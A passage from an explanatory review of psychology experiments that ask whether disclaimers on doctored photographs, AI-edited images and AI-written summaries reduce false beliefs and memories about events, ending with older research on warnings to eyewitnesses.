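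The photographs may have helped students think of related ideas and picture the scene, which would involve both familiarity and imagery. But they may also have made the headlines look more professional and so more credible, which the experiment cannot rule out.

In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (2012), Newman, Garry and colleagues showed students the names of well-known and obscure celebrities and asked them to judge quickly whether a claim about each was true. Half the students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and the other half "This famous person is dead". Some names came with a photograph of the person at work, which could not show whether the person was still alive. For obscure names, the photographs made students more likely to accept whichever claim they were judging.

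The researchers then replaced the photographs with short descriptions for some participants. The description of John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, mentioned his sex, ethnicity and hair, and said he was a political leader with a podium. The descriptions had about the same effect as the pictures. A later experiment found the effect with trivia, such as when a picture of macadamia nuts appeared beside the claim that they belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. The researchers conclude that the effect does not depend on trust in photographs, because any related information helps people imagine that a claim is true. The comparison of words and pictures included only 54 people, so there could still be some difference between the two.

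If they are right, a caption that casts doubt on a photograph will not remove this part of its influence. A genuine photograph of Auschwitz, to which no disclosure caption would apply, could also make an invented biography more believable. Newman and Schwarz likewise point out in *Misinformed by images* that a photograph can mislead even when nobody has altered or generated it.

The celebrity experiments concern general knowledge, but photographs can also change what people believe about their own recent actions. Cardwell, Henkel and colleagues (2016), in *Nonprobative photos rapidly lead people to believe claims*, gave 89 students a bowl, a bag of beans and the names of 40 obscure animals. For each name, students moved a bean to pretend to give the animal food or take food from it. Half a minute after finishing, they judged whether the claim "I gave food to this animal" was true for each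 one. They accepted the claim more often when a photograph of the animal appeared, although no photograph showed an animal eating and nobody had suggested that the claims were true.

In further experiments, photographs had a stronger effect for unfamiliar animals, which are harder to picture unaided. This supports the idea that photographs work by bringing related thoughts to mind. The historical equivalent of an unfamiliar animal is an obscure or invented victim about whom viewers know nothing.

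Photographs do not always have this effect. Cardwell and colleagues found it for positive claims about the past but not for negative ones, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that photographs of celebrities made people more likely to say they were dead. In *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* (2015), Newman, Garry and colleagues replicated the trivia result several times but found that it varied with the circumstances in which people judged the claims. Bogart, Loftus and colleagues' *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect* concerned the distortion of memory for a witnessed event by misleading information that people meet afterwards. The misleading information had its usual effect, but adding photographs did not lead people to accept more claims.

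When the effect does occur, it can last for up to two days, according to The Jury Expert's *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (2013), which cites work by Fenn and colleagues.

### Remembering without believing

People can keep a memory after they stop believing in it, which psychologists call a nonbelieved memory. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget vividly remembered an attempt to kidnap him as an infant. Years later he learned that his nanny had made the story up, but the memory remained. In a 2010 survey of 1,593 undergraduates, nearly a quarter said they remembered an event they did not believe had happened.

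Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, tried to produce such memories in the laboratory. They repeated the doctored-video procedure with 20 participants, who saw themselves apparently performing two actions they had never performed. Participants rated how strongly they believed in and remembered each action on the usual scale from 1 to 8. About four hours later, the researchers told them which clips were fake, and the participants rated the actions again.

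New actions, which participants had neither performed nor seen in the video, serve as the control. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for fake actions than for new ones, and how much of that difference the debriefing removed.

| Rating | Excess before debriefing | Excess after debriefing | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 3.73 | −0.20 | All of it |
| Memory | 3.45 | 1.18 | 66% |

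This matches the prediction for a caption. Once participants knew the clips were fake, they believed in the fake actions no more than in the new ones, but they still remembered the fake ones better. For 25% of the fake actions, participants rated their memory at least three points higher than their belief, compared with 5% before the debriefing.

The false memories that remained after debriefing were usually faint. The average memory rating for the fake actions was then 3.73, below the middle of the scale and far below the 6.48 for actions participants had really performed. Ratings for the real actions had also fallen, by 0.68 for belief and 0.83 for memory, so part of the drop for the fake ones may come from the hours that had passed or from a general loss of trust after the deception. The study had no group that skipped the debriefing, so it cannot separate these causes. It also can't show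 how long the remaining memories last.

In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) followed participants for longer. They debriefed the 123 people in the repeat of the shopping-mall experiment, explaining over a video call that the story was invented. Belief in the story fell at once from 52% to about 7%, but the share who said they remembered getting lost fell only from 14% to 11%. Nine of the 13 people who still reported a memory no longer believed in the event. One participant who felt drawn to the story said, "my gut feeling is telling me yes".

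Three days later, 101 people answered a follow-up survey, and only 6% reported a memory. Some may have needed time to revise what they had described in detail minutes earlier. People who had rated their memories as clearer and easier to access were more likely to keep them, which fits the imagery explanation, although the story came without a picture. The numbers are small, but a patient personal explanation is much stronger than a line of text beside an image, so if it leaves some recollection behind, a caption is unlikely to do better.

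### Scoring belief and recollection separately

In ordinary life, people nearly always believe what they remember. When participants in an earlier study rated ten possible childhood events, belief was at least as strong as memory 95.7% of the time, so researchers can often treat a report of remembering as a sign of belief. After a debriefing, however, people can still remember an event they no longer believe happened, and a caption may have the same effect.

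The result then depends on whether researchers measure belief or memory. The debriefing in Clark and colleagues' experiment removed all of the harm to people's beliefs but left a third of the harm to their memories. Averaging the two ratings would give about 86% and hide this difference. A caption could appear to succeed in one experiment and fail in another only because one team asked people what had happened and the other asked what they remembered.

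For most purposes, believing an event happened matters more than recollecting it. *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) cites research in which people received a false suggestion that a certain food had once made them ill. Those who believed the suggestion were more likely to change their behaviour than those who simply remembered the event. Someone who can picture the girl on the tricycle but knows that AI made her is unlikely to repeat her story as fact. Recollection matters more for people who testify about their own past, and it could matter for anyone who later forgets the caption, because the scene may then seem like a memory again.

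Questions about recollection also need careful wording. A viewer who has seen the captioned Chernobyl clip may answer yes to "Do you remember footage of the explosion?" That answer is true, because the viewer did see the clip. Counting it as a false memory would make the caption look useless. Researchers need to ask whether the footage is genuine, whether the viewer remembers seeing it in 1986, and where else they might have seen it.

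## What happened when doctored photographs of real events carried a disclaimer?

The closest test of an ordinary disclosure caption is a 2013 experiment that Nash (2017) describes, along with two follow-ups, in *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs*. People who saw a doctored photograph with a note saying it had been Photoshopped still overestimated how many protesters had been at the event. Nash concluded that a doctored photograph can change beliefs even when it is openly fake.

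Only the doctored photograph of the 2012 Olympic torch relay carried a disclaimer. Axios' *Deepfakes and false memories* (2019) overstated the finding by reporting that this photograph and one of the 2011 Royal Wedding both misled some viewers despite written disclaimers. Nash's figures suggest that the disclaimer reduced the harm, but the experiment was too small to measure by how much.

### The Olympic torch relay

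Nash, a psychologist at Aston University, adapted the method that Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus had used with pictures of protests in Beijing and Rome. He recruited 203 adults living in the UK, about three-quarters of them women, with an average age of 25. The genuine photograph showed a runner carrying the Olympic torch past cheering crowds. A graphic artist added anti-Olympic placards and many riot police, and made the runner look worried.

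Nash randomly assigned participants to see the genuine photograph, the doctored one, or the doctored one with a prominent box in the upper left corner that read "Note: This image has been Photoshopped". He expected the note to weaken the picture's effect without removing it, because earlier studies had found that warnings rarely protect people completely from misleading information.

Participants first wrote down which event they thought the picture showed. They then saw it again under a line stating that it showed the torch relay, and rated how well they remembered the event. The average rating was 3.73 out of 5. The picture then disappeared, and participants answered the other questions from memory.

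Nash chose one question in advance as the main test. It asked how many of every 1,000 people lining the streets had come to protest. The other eight were exploratory, and covered matters such as arrests, injuries, damage and whether participants would attend a similar event. Answers differed significantly between the groups on three of the nine questions:

| Question | Genuine photo | Doctored photo | Doctored photo with note |
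|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters per 1,000 spectators (median) | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Protesters per 1,000 spectators (mean) | 33 | 68 | 59 |
| Police success in controlling crowds, 1–5 (mean) | 4.19 | 3.85 | 3.92 |
| How smoothly the relay went, 1–5 (mean) | 4.00 | 3.54 | 3.66 |

On all three questions, the group that saw the doctored photograph with a disclaimer differed significantly from the group that saw the genuine photograph, but not from the group that saw the doctored one without a disclaimer. Nash took this to mean that the disclaimer had not cancelled the doctored photograph's effect.

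### How much harm did the note remove?

How much the disclaimer helped depends heavily on which average one uses. The doctored picture raised the median estimate by 30 protesters per 1,000, and the disclaimer removed 25 of those, or 83% of the increase. By the means, it removed only 25%. The means are unreliable because a few people gave enormous estimates, which is why the mean in the genuine-photo group is more than six times the median. The medians are crude too, since people tend to answer in round numbers and a few answers can move a median from 10 to 20.

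Nash's measure of effect size avoids both problems. It starts from the chance that a random person in one group gives a higher estimate than a random person in another, with 50% meaning no difference. His published effect sizes imply that someone who saw the doctored picture gave a higher estimate than someone who saw the genuine one about 72% of the time, compared with about 63% when the doctored picture had a caption. Converted to standard deviations, the effect fell from 0.82 to 0.48 with the caption, a reduction of about 42%.

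That estimate is very uncertain. Comparing the captioned and uncaptioned groups directly gives a reduction of 0.27 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a reduction of about 0.61 to an increase of about 0.07. The note may have done nothing, or it may have removed about three-quarters of the effect. Even if it removed half, an experiment with 65 people in one group and 71 in the other would miss the difference about one time in three.

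A non-significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the note had no effect. Nash would have needed about 430 people in each group to show that any effect was smaller than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. The result does support the narrower conclusion that the note left some of the harm in place, because the captioned group's estimates were clearly higher than the genuine-photo group's.

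Even this depends on the comparison group. Someone who completely disregards a fake picture is in the same position as someone who never saw one, but Nash had no group without a picture. The genuine photograph showed cheering crowds, which may have lowered estimates of protest. If people who had seen no picture would have given a median of 10 per 1,000, the note would have removed all the harm by that measure. Comparison with the genuine photograph would understate the note's effect only if people without a picture would have guessed more protesters than people who saw the cheering crowd, which seems likely.

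The note seems to have done less on the other two questions. Judging by the mean ratings, it removed about a fifth of the picture's effect on ratings of the police and about a quarter of its effect on how smoothly the relay seemed to have gone. These shares are even less certain because the picture's effects on these ratings were smaller.

### Did people notice the note and believe it?

Some participants may have missed the note. Nash tested this in a pilot in which 32 volunteers saw the same materials and then reported what the note had said. Twenty-seven of them (84%) could repeat the gist. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 93%.

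People missing the note cannot explain most of the remaining effect. If the note had worked perfectly for the 84% who noticed it and not at all for the rest, the effect would have fallen from 0.82 to about 0.13 standard deviations, but it fell only to 0.48. If the note helped only the people who noticed it, it removed about half of the effect among them (a 42% overall reduction ÷ 84%).

The disclaimer is more likely to have fallen short because some participants misunderstood it or didn't believe it. Nash acknowledges that some may not have understood "Photoshopped", or may have assumed that someone had only adjusted the colours. Magazines routinely retouched photographs, so a reader in 2013 could reasonably have taken the word to mean retouching and had no reason to doubt that the riot police were there. The researcher's statement that the picture depicted the torch relay could also have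 reassured people that the scene was basically real, despite the disclaimer.

People also keep some trust in pictures that carry a more explicit label. In *This photograph has been altered*, Shen, Kasra and O'Brien (2021) showed 2,440 people fake news pictures on simulated web and social media pages. Some saw a dial reading "Altered", with an explanation that the picture was "fake and manipulated". They rated its credibility at 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.69 for people who saw no label. The label lowered the rating by 1.16 points, about 43% of the distance from the unlabelled rating to the bottom of the scale. The researchers did not ask what people believed or remembered about the events.

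Nash never asked the captioned group how far they trusted the picture, so his explanation of the result is open to doubt. He argues that familiarity or mental imagery must have been at work, since the note had undermined the picture's credibility. But if the group still half-trusted the picture, credibility alone could explain why it continued to influence them. Under either explanation, this particular note did not fully protect people. A clearer note should help if the problem was leftover trust, but would help much less if the problem was familiarity.

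In the debriefing experiment by Clark, Nash and colleagues, false beliefs disappeared after the researchers told participants exactly which clips were fake. The note on the torch relay picture did not identify the false details. Nash did not test a more specific note, such as "The protesters and riot police were added", which would have been closer to the debriefing.

### Good and bad fakes of the Royal Wedding

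Nash's two other experiments used no written note. Instead, he used deliberately bad editing so that people could not mistake the alteration for retouching.

The genuine photograph showed Prince William and Kate Middleton driving past cheering crowds on their wedding day. The graphic artist added protesters with placards and extra police on foot, horseback and motorcycle. The artist made one version as convincing as possible. In the bad version, the additions were the wrong size or colour, some were coarsely pixelated, and a police motorcycle had no front wheel. In the second wedding experiment, Nash made the bad version worse by giving some additions coloured edges, as if they had been badly cut out of another picture.

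The first wedding experiment, in 2013, had 174 participants, and the second, in 2014, had 217. The second used a cover story about patriotism and several decoy questions about policing, so that suspicious participants would guess the wrong purpose. Only five guessed anything close to the real purpose, and Nash excluded them. The table gives means, with medians in brackets.

| Estimate | Genuine photo | Well-doctored photo | Badly doctored photo |
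|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters per 1,000, first experiment | 17 (3) | 62 (11) | 46 (10) |
| Arrests, first experiment | 156 (20) | 213 (35) | 213 (50) |
| Protesters per 1,000, second experiment | 29 (10) | 78 (20) | 60 (10) |
| Arrests, second experiment | 35 (10) | 45 (15.5) | 70 (20) |

The bad fakes significantly raised estimates of protesters and arrests in both experiments, and they did not differ significantly from the good ones on either question. Nash's text gives the wrong direction for the effect in the second experiment, but his table shows the same direction as in the first. In the first experiment, people who saw either fake also thought the public had been less supportive of the wedding, but this result did not recur in the second.

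A badly doctored photograph is a poor substitute for a caption because viewers may not notice its flaws. Nash showed that the bad version was unconvincing by asking separate groups of volunteers to rate the pictures from 1 to 7. In the second experiment's check, it averaged 2.10, the good version 5.90 and the genuine photograph 6.25. But he had told these volunteers that every picture was doctored, so they were looking for flaws. Participants in the main experiments were told nothing about authenticity and only had to name the event. Many could have glanced at the crowd and recognised the couple without noticing the motorcycle's missing wheel.

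This may be why the quality of the fake had so little effect on Nash's participants, whereas Guo and colleagues found that people believed false headlines more when they found the accompanying AI-generated pictures realistic. Guo and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that paying attention to a picture's properties can lower belief in a false headline. If so, a flaw protects only people who look closely enough to see it. A written note has the advantage of directing people's attention.

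### The pooled results

Nash combined the three experiments in a small meta-analysis, treating the captioned picture and the two bad fakes as one category of "unbelievable" fakes. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals, for the three questions on which pictures had a detectable pooled effect. In the right-hand column, a negative number means unbelievable fakes had less effect than believable ones.

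| Question | Believable fake vs genuine | Unbelievable fake vs genuine | Unbelievable vs believable fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters | 0.70 (0.50 to 0.90) | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.70) | −0.20 (−0.40 to 0.00) |
| Arrests | 0.32 (0.12 to 0.52) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.63) | 0.11 (−0.09 to 0.31) |
| Violence | 0.29 (0.09 to 0.50) | 0.17 (−0.05 to 0.38) | −0.14 (−0.34 to 0.06) |

Both kinds of fake photo raised estimates of how many protesters there were. The increase held even under the much stricter 99.9% intervals, which Nash calculated because asking so many questions makes false positives more likely.

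The evidence that unbelievable fakes did less harm is borderline. They raised estimates of the number of protesters less than believable fakes did in all three experiments, by 0.27, 0.08 and 0.22 standard deviations. The pooled interval only just reaches zero. Nash had predicted a reduction, so he could have defended a one-sided test, which would be significant on the published figures (p ≈ 0.03). However, choosing that test after seeing the results would be hard to justify. His conclusion that there was "no strong evidence" of a reliable reduction is fair, but it does not mean there was good evidence of no reduction.

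For arrests, the pattern was reversed. The unbelievable fakes raised estimates slightly more than the believable ones did, and in the torch relay experiment both doctored versions doubled the median estimate from 10 to 20. Neither picture showed an arrest, so participants who gave higher figures presumably inferred them from the police and placards. The note might be less effective against such inferences than against what the picture shows directly, but the differences are too small and uncertain to establish this.

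Only about a third of the pooled comparison comes from the torch relay experiment, so the pooled figures mostly reflect bad editing. Only the torch relay result bears directly on captions.

### What kinds of harm did the pictures do?

The doctored photographs affected only a minority of answers in Nash's study. He found far fewer significant effects than Sacchi and her co-authors, who had found them in 16 of 27 tests, and none of his pooled results showed a change in people's attitudes or in their willingness to attend or protest at future events. Most of his questions therefore can't show whether captions work. On the main question, the effect was statistically substantial but modest in absolute terms. The median viewer thought that protesters made up 0.5% of the spectators in the genuine photograph, 3.5% in the doctored one without a caption, and 1% in the doctored one with a caption.

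The choice of events may also have made the fakes more effective. The press had speculated about protests before both the relay and the wedding, although both passed with little disruption. Nash suggests that participants may have recalled images of unrest elsewhere, or what they had imagined at the time, and attached them to the event. If a fake showed something nobody had expected, people might have fewer such images to recall.

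Nash's questions also measured belief more than recollection. He told participants to answer from memory, but nobody remembers how many of every 1,000 spectators were protesters, so they had to estimate. He never asked whether they remembered seeing riot police in 2012. The experiment shows that a note can leave a false belief partly intact, but it provides no direct evidence about false memories. If captions resemble debriefings, which remove false beliefs more thoroughly than false memories, a note might reduce false memories even less than it reduces false beliefs.

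### The missing delay

Participants answered the questions moments after the picture disappeared, so, as Nash points out, forgetting the note cannot explain why the picture still influenced them. The short delay also made the experiment a best case for remembering the note. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 UK adults saw the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI-generated image, some of which carried a credit or label. When the researchers later asked where the picture had come from, participants remembered poorly.

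A delay could also weaken the picture's influence. People may forget the riot police as well as the disclaimer, and the harm after a month depends on which they forget faster. Nash asked whether doctored photographs grow more influential as doubts about their source turn into a vague sense of familiarity, but left that for later research.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the torch relay experiment, or to have tested whether captions on AI-generated historical images change what people believe or remember about the past. *The influence of incorrectly labelled AI-generated images on subjective feelings of truth*, a master's thesis (Grubbs, 2025), comes fairly close. Its three experiments examined how "AI-generated" labels on images affect whether people feel that an accompanying statement is true and whether they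 remember it, but remembering a statement is different from remembering an event.

An "AI-generated" caption could work better than Nash's note, because it implies that no camera recorded the scene, whereas "Photoshopped" implies that someone altered a real photograph. The AI caption gives viewers a reason to reject everything in a wholly invented picture, such as the girl on the tricycle. But if it were attached to the altered photograph of schoolchildren praying in 1944, it would be about as vague as Nash's note.

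Nash made his data public in August 2017, so other researchers can reanalyse the caption's effect, but reanalysis can't make the groups larger. A new experiment would need about 215 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction the size of the one in his data. It would also need a second test some weeks later and a group that sees no picture.

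## What happened when AI-edited images were labelled?

Nash's note concerned Photoshop. The evidence people usually cite against AI labels comes from a later MIT Media Lab experiment, in which participants looked at pictures and, minutes later, saw AI-edited copies with a label such as "AI-enhanced image". They still made more mistakes about the originals, so a labelled fake can distort memory. The experiment couldn't measure how much the label helped, because nobody saw the edited pictures without one.

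### Twenty-four pictures, seen twice

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, recruited 200 adults in the United States, half of them women, with an average age of 38. Participants first had two minutes to swipe through 24 genuine pictures, about five seconds each. Some showed everyday scenes such as a wedding, and others were news or documentary pictures, such as politicians shaking hands or a portrait of a NASA astronaut.

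After playing Pac-Man for two minutes, participants saw a second set of pictures. The researchers had randomly divided them into four groups of about 50. The control group saw the same 24 pictures again. Another group saw the set with 12 of the pictures altered using Photoshop's AI tools. The other two groups watched five-second videos made by Dream Machine, an AI video generator. One group's videos were made from the original pictures and the other's from the edited set. Many of the edits changed what a picture meant. For example, the researchers removed melting ice from one picture, added a military vehicle to another and changed a runner's ethnicity.

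Participants then answered 24 questions about the originals, such as "Did you remember seeing the bride smiling in the original picture?" Each question came with a copy of the picture with the important detail masked. People could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. The table covers the 12 pictures that had an edited version.

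| Second set | False answers | Unsure | Correct answers | Confidence in false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures (control) | 18.9% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 4.54 |
| Videos made from original pictures | 23.7% | 18.2% | 58.2% | 4.38 |
| AI-edited pictures | 31.4% | 14.7% | 53.9% | 5.03 |
| Videos made from AI-edited pictures | 38.7% | 17.5% | 43.8% | 5.41 |

The edited still pictures raised false answers by 12.5 percentage points, or one and a half extra mistakes per person out of 12. Videos made from the edited pictures roughly doubled the control group's rate. Both increases were statistically significant, but the researchers do not list the gap in false answers between edited videos and edited stills as significant. On the 12 pictures that had no edited version, the four groups made about the same number of mistakes (P = 0.72), so the extra errors seem to come from the edits.

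People who watched edited videos were also more confident in their wrong answers than the control group was. The smaller rise in confidence for edited stills is not among the significant differences. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also calculated a score by adding up people's confidence in their correct answers and subtracting their confidence in their wrong ones. It fell from 32.1 in the control group to 15.8 for edited stills and 3.0 for edited videos, so in the video group, confidence in wrong answers nearly cancelled out confidence in correct ones.

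Some kinds of edit raised the rate of false answers much more than others. In stills, changes to people raised it from 19.0% to 41.8%, and changes to surroundings raised it from 9.5% to 24.8%. Changes to objects raised it only from 15.6% to 20.9% in stills, but to 36.7% in videos. Each category had only about three pictures, so a single memorable edit could account for much of the difference. The researchers report that changes to surroundings had the largest relative increase, with edited videos producing 2.2 times the control rate, but the averages they report give 3.5 times.

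### What the wrong answers measured

The questions covered added and removed details in balanced numbers, but the two kinds of mistake mean different things. Someone who agrees that they saw soldiers in a picture that had none is reporting a false memory, while someone who denies having seen a uniform that the researchers had edited out may have forgotten it. The second picture probably encouraged the denial, but a person can deny a real detail without remembering anything false.

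The researchers also did not separate recollection from belief, which the remember/know procedure does. A participant might have agreed that the bride was smiling because brides usually smile. The control group's 18.9% roughly accounts for such guesses, since its members also answered after only a few seconds' viewing.

The control group also had an advantage, because seeing the genuine pictures again refreshed their memory of them. A participant in another group who understood the label perfectly and disregarded every edited picture would still have seen the originals only once, and would probably have made more mistakes than the control group. Part of the 12.5-point gap may therefore be harm that no label could remove.

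### The documentary and archival pictures

Four of the 12 edited pictures were classed as documentary and archival, a category that included historical events and figures, along with documentary-style shots of cultures and natural phenomena. False answers for these pictures differed significantly between the groups (P = 0.00003), and rose from the control group to the edited videos as they did in the full set.

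A standard conversion of the test statistics allows a rough comparison between categories. The group people were in explains about 11% of the variation in their rankings for the documentary pictures, 13% for four news pictures and 5% for four everyday ones. There are too few pictures in each category to establish that historical pictures are more vulnerable than family snapshots, but the results give no reason to think they are safer.

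Participants had first seen these pictures only minutes earlier, and they answered questions about what the pictures had shown, not about historical events. The closest real case is someone who knows the genuine photograph of the man in front of the tanks in Beijing and later sees an AI-altered copy. People who see the girl on the tricycle have no original to confuse with the fake, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

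### The group that nobody included

Measuring a label's benefit requires a group that sees the same fake without the label. The MIT experiment gives figures of 31.4% for captioned still pictures and 18.9% for the control, but none for uncaptioned pictures. The table therefore uses several hypothetical uncaptioned figures to estimate the share of harm removed.

| False answers if the edited pictures had no label (invented) | Share of harm removed by the label |
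|---|---|
| 28% | −37% (the label made things worse) |
| 31.4% | 0% |
| 35% | 22% |
| 40% | 41% |
| 50% | 60% |

Every row is consistent with the experiment's results. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that they included the label "to investigate its effectiveness", and they treat the increase in false memories as a sign that passive labels may be insufficient. They are right if "insufficient" means that some harm remained, but many readers will take it to mean that the labels did little, which the experiment can't show. They list the short exposure, the small set of pictures and the all-American sample as limitations, but not the missing group.

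The control figure of 18.9% may also be too high a baseline. According to the method section, participants in every group saw the label, including the control group, who saw the unedited pictures again. If the label made them wary of the second set, they may have gained less from seeing the pictures twice. Separating the effect of the edits from the effect of the label would require both edited and unedited pictures, each with and without a label, but the experiment included only the labelled versions.

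For still pictures, the other half would have needed only two more groups of 50. Given how much people's scores varied in this experiment, about 55 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a label that lowered false answers from 40% to 31.4%. Detecting a drop of less than four points from 35% would take about 300 per group.

According to *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it*, a later press column on the MIT Media Lab's website, the manipulation occurs "even when subjects know they're looking at AI-generated text and images". This overstates what participants had reason to know, at least about the images.

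### What "enhanced" told people

To most people, "enhanced" means improved, as when a phone camera brightens faces and sharpens edges. The cover story encouraged this reading, because the researchers told participants that they would see images, then "filtered" versions of them, and afterwards give feedback on the filter. Instagram filters mostly change colour and light. The consent form mentioned possible deception, but nobody told participants what the edits were. A participant who saw "AI-enhanced image" on a wedding photograph had little reason to suspect that AI had changed the bride's expression.

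The label could not have helped suspicious participants find the fakes, because it seems to have covered the whole second set, in which half the pictures had no edits to their content. For the control group, the label was false for all 24 pictures. Participants who noticed that many labelled pictures looked exactly like the originals might reasonably have concluded that the label meant very little.

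The label's exact wording is uncertain. The researchers give it as "enhanced image" in one place and "AI-enhanced image" in another, and their discussion describes it as indicating that AI had altered the content. Without "AI", it would hardly count as a disclosure caption. They also report no check on whether participants noticed the label, whereas Nash at least ran a pilot. In the model of a caption's path from screen to memory, neither P(notice) nor P(believe) is known for this label, though its wording gives some reason to think that P(believe) was low.

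Part of the trouble is that the experiment had two conflicting aims. The researchers wanted to imitate both everyday life, in which apps and friends often alter pictures without telling the viewer, and platforms that label AI content. A vague label and a story about filters suit the first aim, but a test of disclosure would need a label that plainly says the picture shows things that were not there.

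These details come from the 2024 preprint. The final version, *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), appeared at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, in April 2025. Its abstract has the same four groups and headline results, including the 2.05-fold increase in false memories for edited videos. The paper's main finding concerns the edits, and neither abstract mentions the label. The case against labels comes from the preprint's discussion.

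### Telling people that AI wrote the text

Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno (2026) compared an AI label with an alternative, but they used text rather than images. Their experiment, reported in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested whether mistakes in AI-written summaries distort people's memory of an accident they had watched on video.

The method adapts a 1978 experiment by Loftus and two colleagues, who showed people slides of a car accident and then misled some of them about a road sign. In the new version, participants watched a 25-second animated clip in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, and then answered 12 questions about the clip, each with two possible answers. Of the 331 US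 adults who completed both sessions, 328 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed only their answers.

Of the people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Participants averaged 91.4% on the other 11 questions, so their memory was otherwise good.

The researchers planted the error themselves. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) points out that some coverage missed this, and that the experiment did not test the mistakes AI models make unprompted. Such mistakes were common in a separate part of the study, where ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 20 summaries of the two clips and 19 left out the collision. Twenty summaries are too few to give an error rate for AI summaries in general.

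The gap of nearly 39 points probably exaggerates how much the misleading summary harmed memory. The accurate summary repeated the answer shortly before the test, which must have helped some people who had forgotten or never noticed the sign. The experiment had no summary that left the sign out, so nobody knows how well people would have done unaided. The 44.8% is also close to the 50% that guessing would produce. Its 95% interval runs from about 37% to 52%, so the difference could easily be chance, although SmarterArticles calls the result worse than a coin toss.

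The researchers also told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had, though ChatGPT had written the underlying text in every case. Among people who read a misleading summary, 46.3% chose the correct sign when they thought AI had written it, compared with 43.4% when they thought a person had, a difference that was not significant. These figures come from *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Хусаинов, 2026), a report on the Russian medical news site Medical Insider. The researchers also found no significant link between the effect and how much people trusted AI or how often they used chatbots.

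Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes this as "zero cognitive defense", which is too strong. The percentages correspond to about 37 of 80 people in one group and 36 of 83 in the other, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 points worse with the AI label to 18 points better. With the accurate-summary group as the control, the label removed about 7% of the harm, but a reduction of up to 45% would also fit the data. The best estimate is still small, and it comes from a real comparison, which the MIT experiment lacks.

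Disclosure also made little difference in a study of text. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people read about historical events. Those who read AI-generated summaries scored higher on knowledge tests than those who read experts' blog posts or Wikipedia articles, and this advantage was about the same whether or not they knew that AI had written the summaries.

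Readers can sensibly ignore an AI byline on a summary, because AI and human writers can both describe an accident correctly, and the byline alone does not mean that any particular detail is wrong. An AI label on an altered photograph that is mostly true, like the colourised picture of the schoolchildren, does not mean that either. The summary experiment is therefore a better guide to those labels than to labels on wholly invented pictures.

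More active measures can help somewhat. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, tested the effect of an AI-generated police report. Errors in the report distorted people's memory of the incident. *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, a conference abstract also by Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), reports that two safeguards gave partial protection, one of which was having people actively review the report.

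## How well do warnings protect memory, and for how long?

Nash and the MIT researchers questioned people minutes after showing them a labelled picture, but a caption on Facebook has to work for much longer. Memory researchers have tested warnings to witnesses about misleading accounts since the early 1980s, and persuasion researchers have studied people who remember a message but forget why they distrusted it. These older studies suggest that warnings help a good deal when people get them just before answering questions, but can wear off within two weeks if nobody repeats them.

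### Where a warning can go

Most of the memory research uses the same three stages as the experiment on AI summaries of a car accident. Participants witness an event, read or hear an account that contains false details, and then take a memory test. The misinformation effect is the difference between their answers and those of people who were given no false details. Fewer people may remember a true detail, such as the real road sign, or more may report the false one.

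Researchers can warn participants before the misleading account, after it, or just before the test. A disclosure caption appears together with the picture, so it doesn't exactly match any of these. If a platform covers the image with a notice that users must click away, the caption works much like an advance warning. If viewers see the picture first and read the caption later, it is more like a warning after the misleading account. It least resembles a warning just before the test, since nobody reminds Facebook users of the caption when the girl on the tricycle comes up in conversation a month later.

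### Warnings in advance

In 1982, Greene, Flynn and Loftus compared warnings given before and after a misleading account, in what seems to have been the first experiment of its kind (described in Blank and Launay, 2014, *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*). Some participants learned that the police cadet who had written the account was inexperienced, so parts of it might be inaccurate. Learning this before reading the account reduced how much it misled people but didn't eliminate the effect, and learning it afterwards didn't reduce the effect compared with no warning.

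In a 1980 experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw, a misleading account of a car accident had practically no effect on people's memory when they knew it came from the driver's lawyer. Higham (2017) suggests that advance warnings work because people can probably spot the false details as they come across them.

Jessica Karanian and colleagues studied the timing of warnings again in 2020, this time with brain scans. Their participants watched a silent video of a crime and later heard a spoken account in which the researchers had changed some details. Warnings reduced errors whether they came before or after the account. According to Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020), advance warnings also helped when people had to testify more than once.

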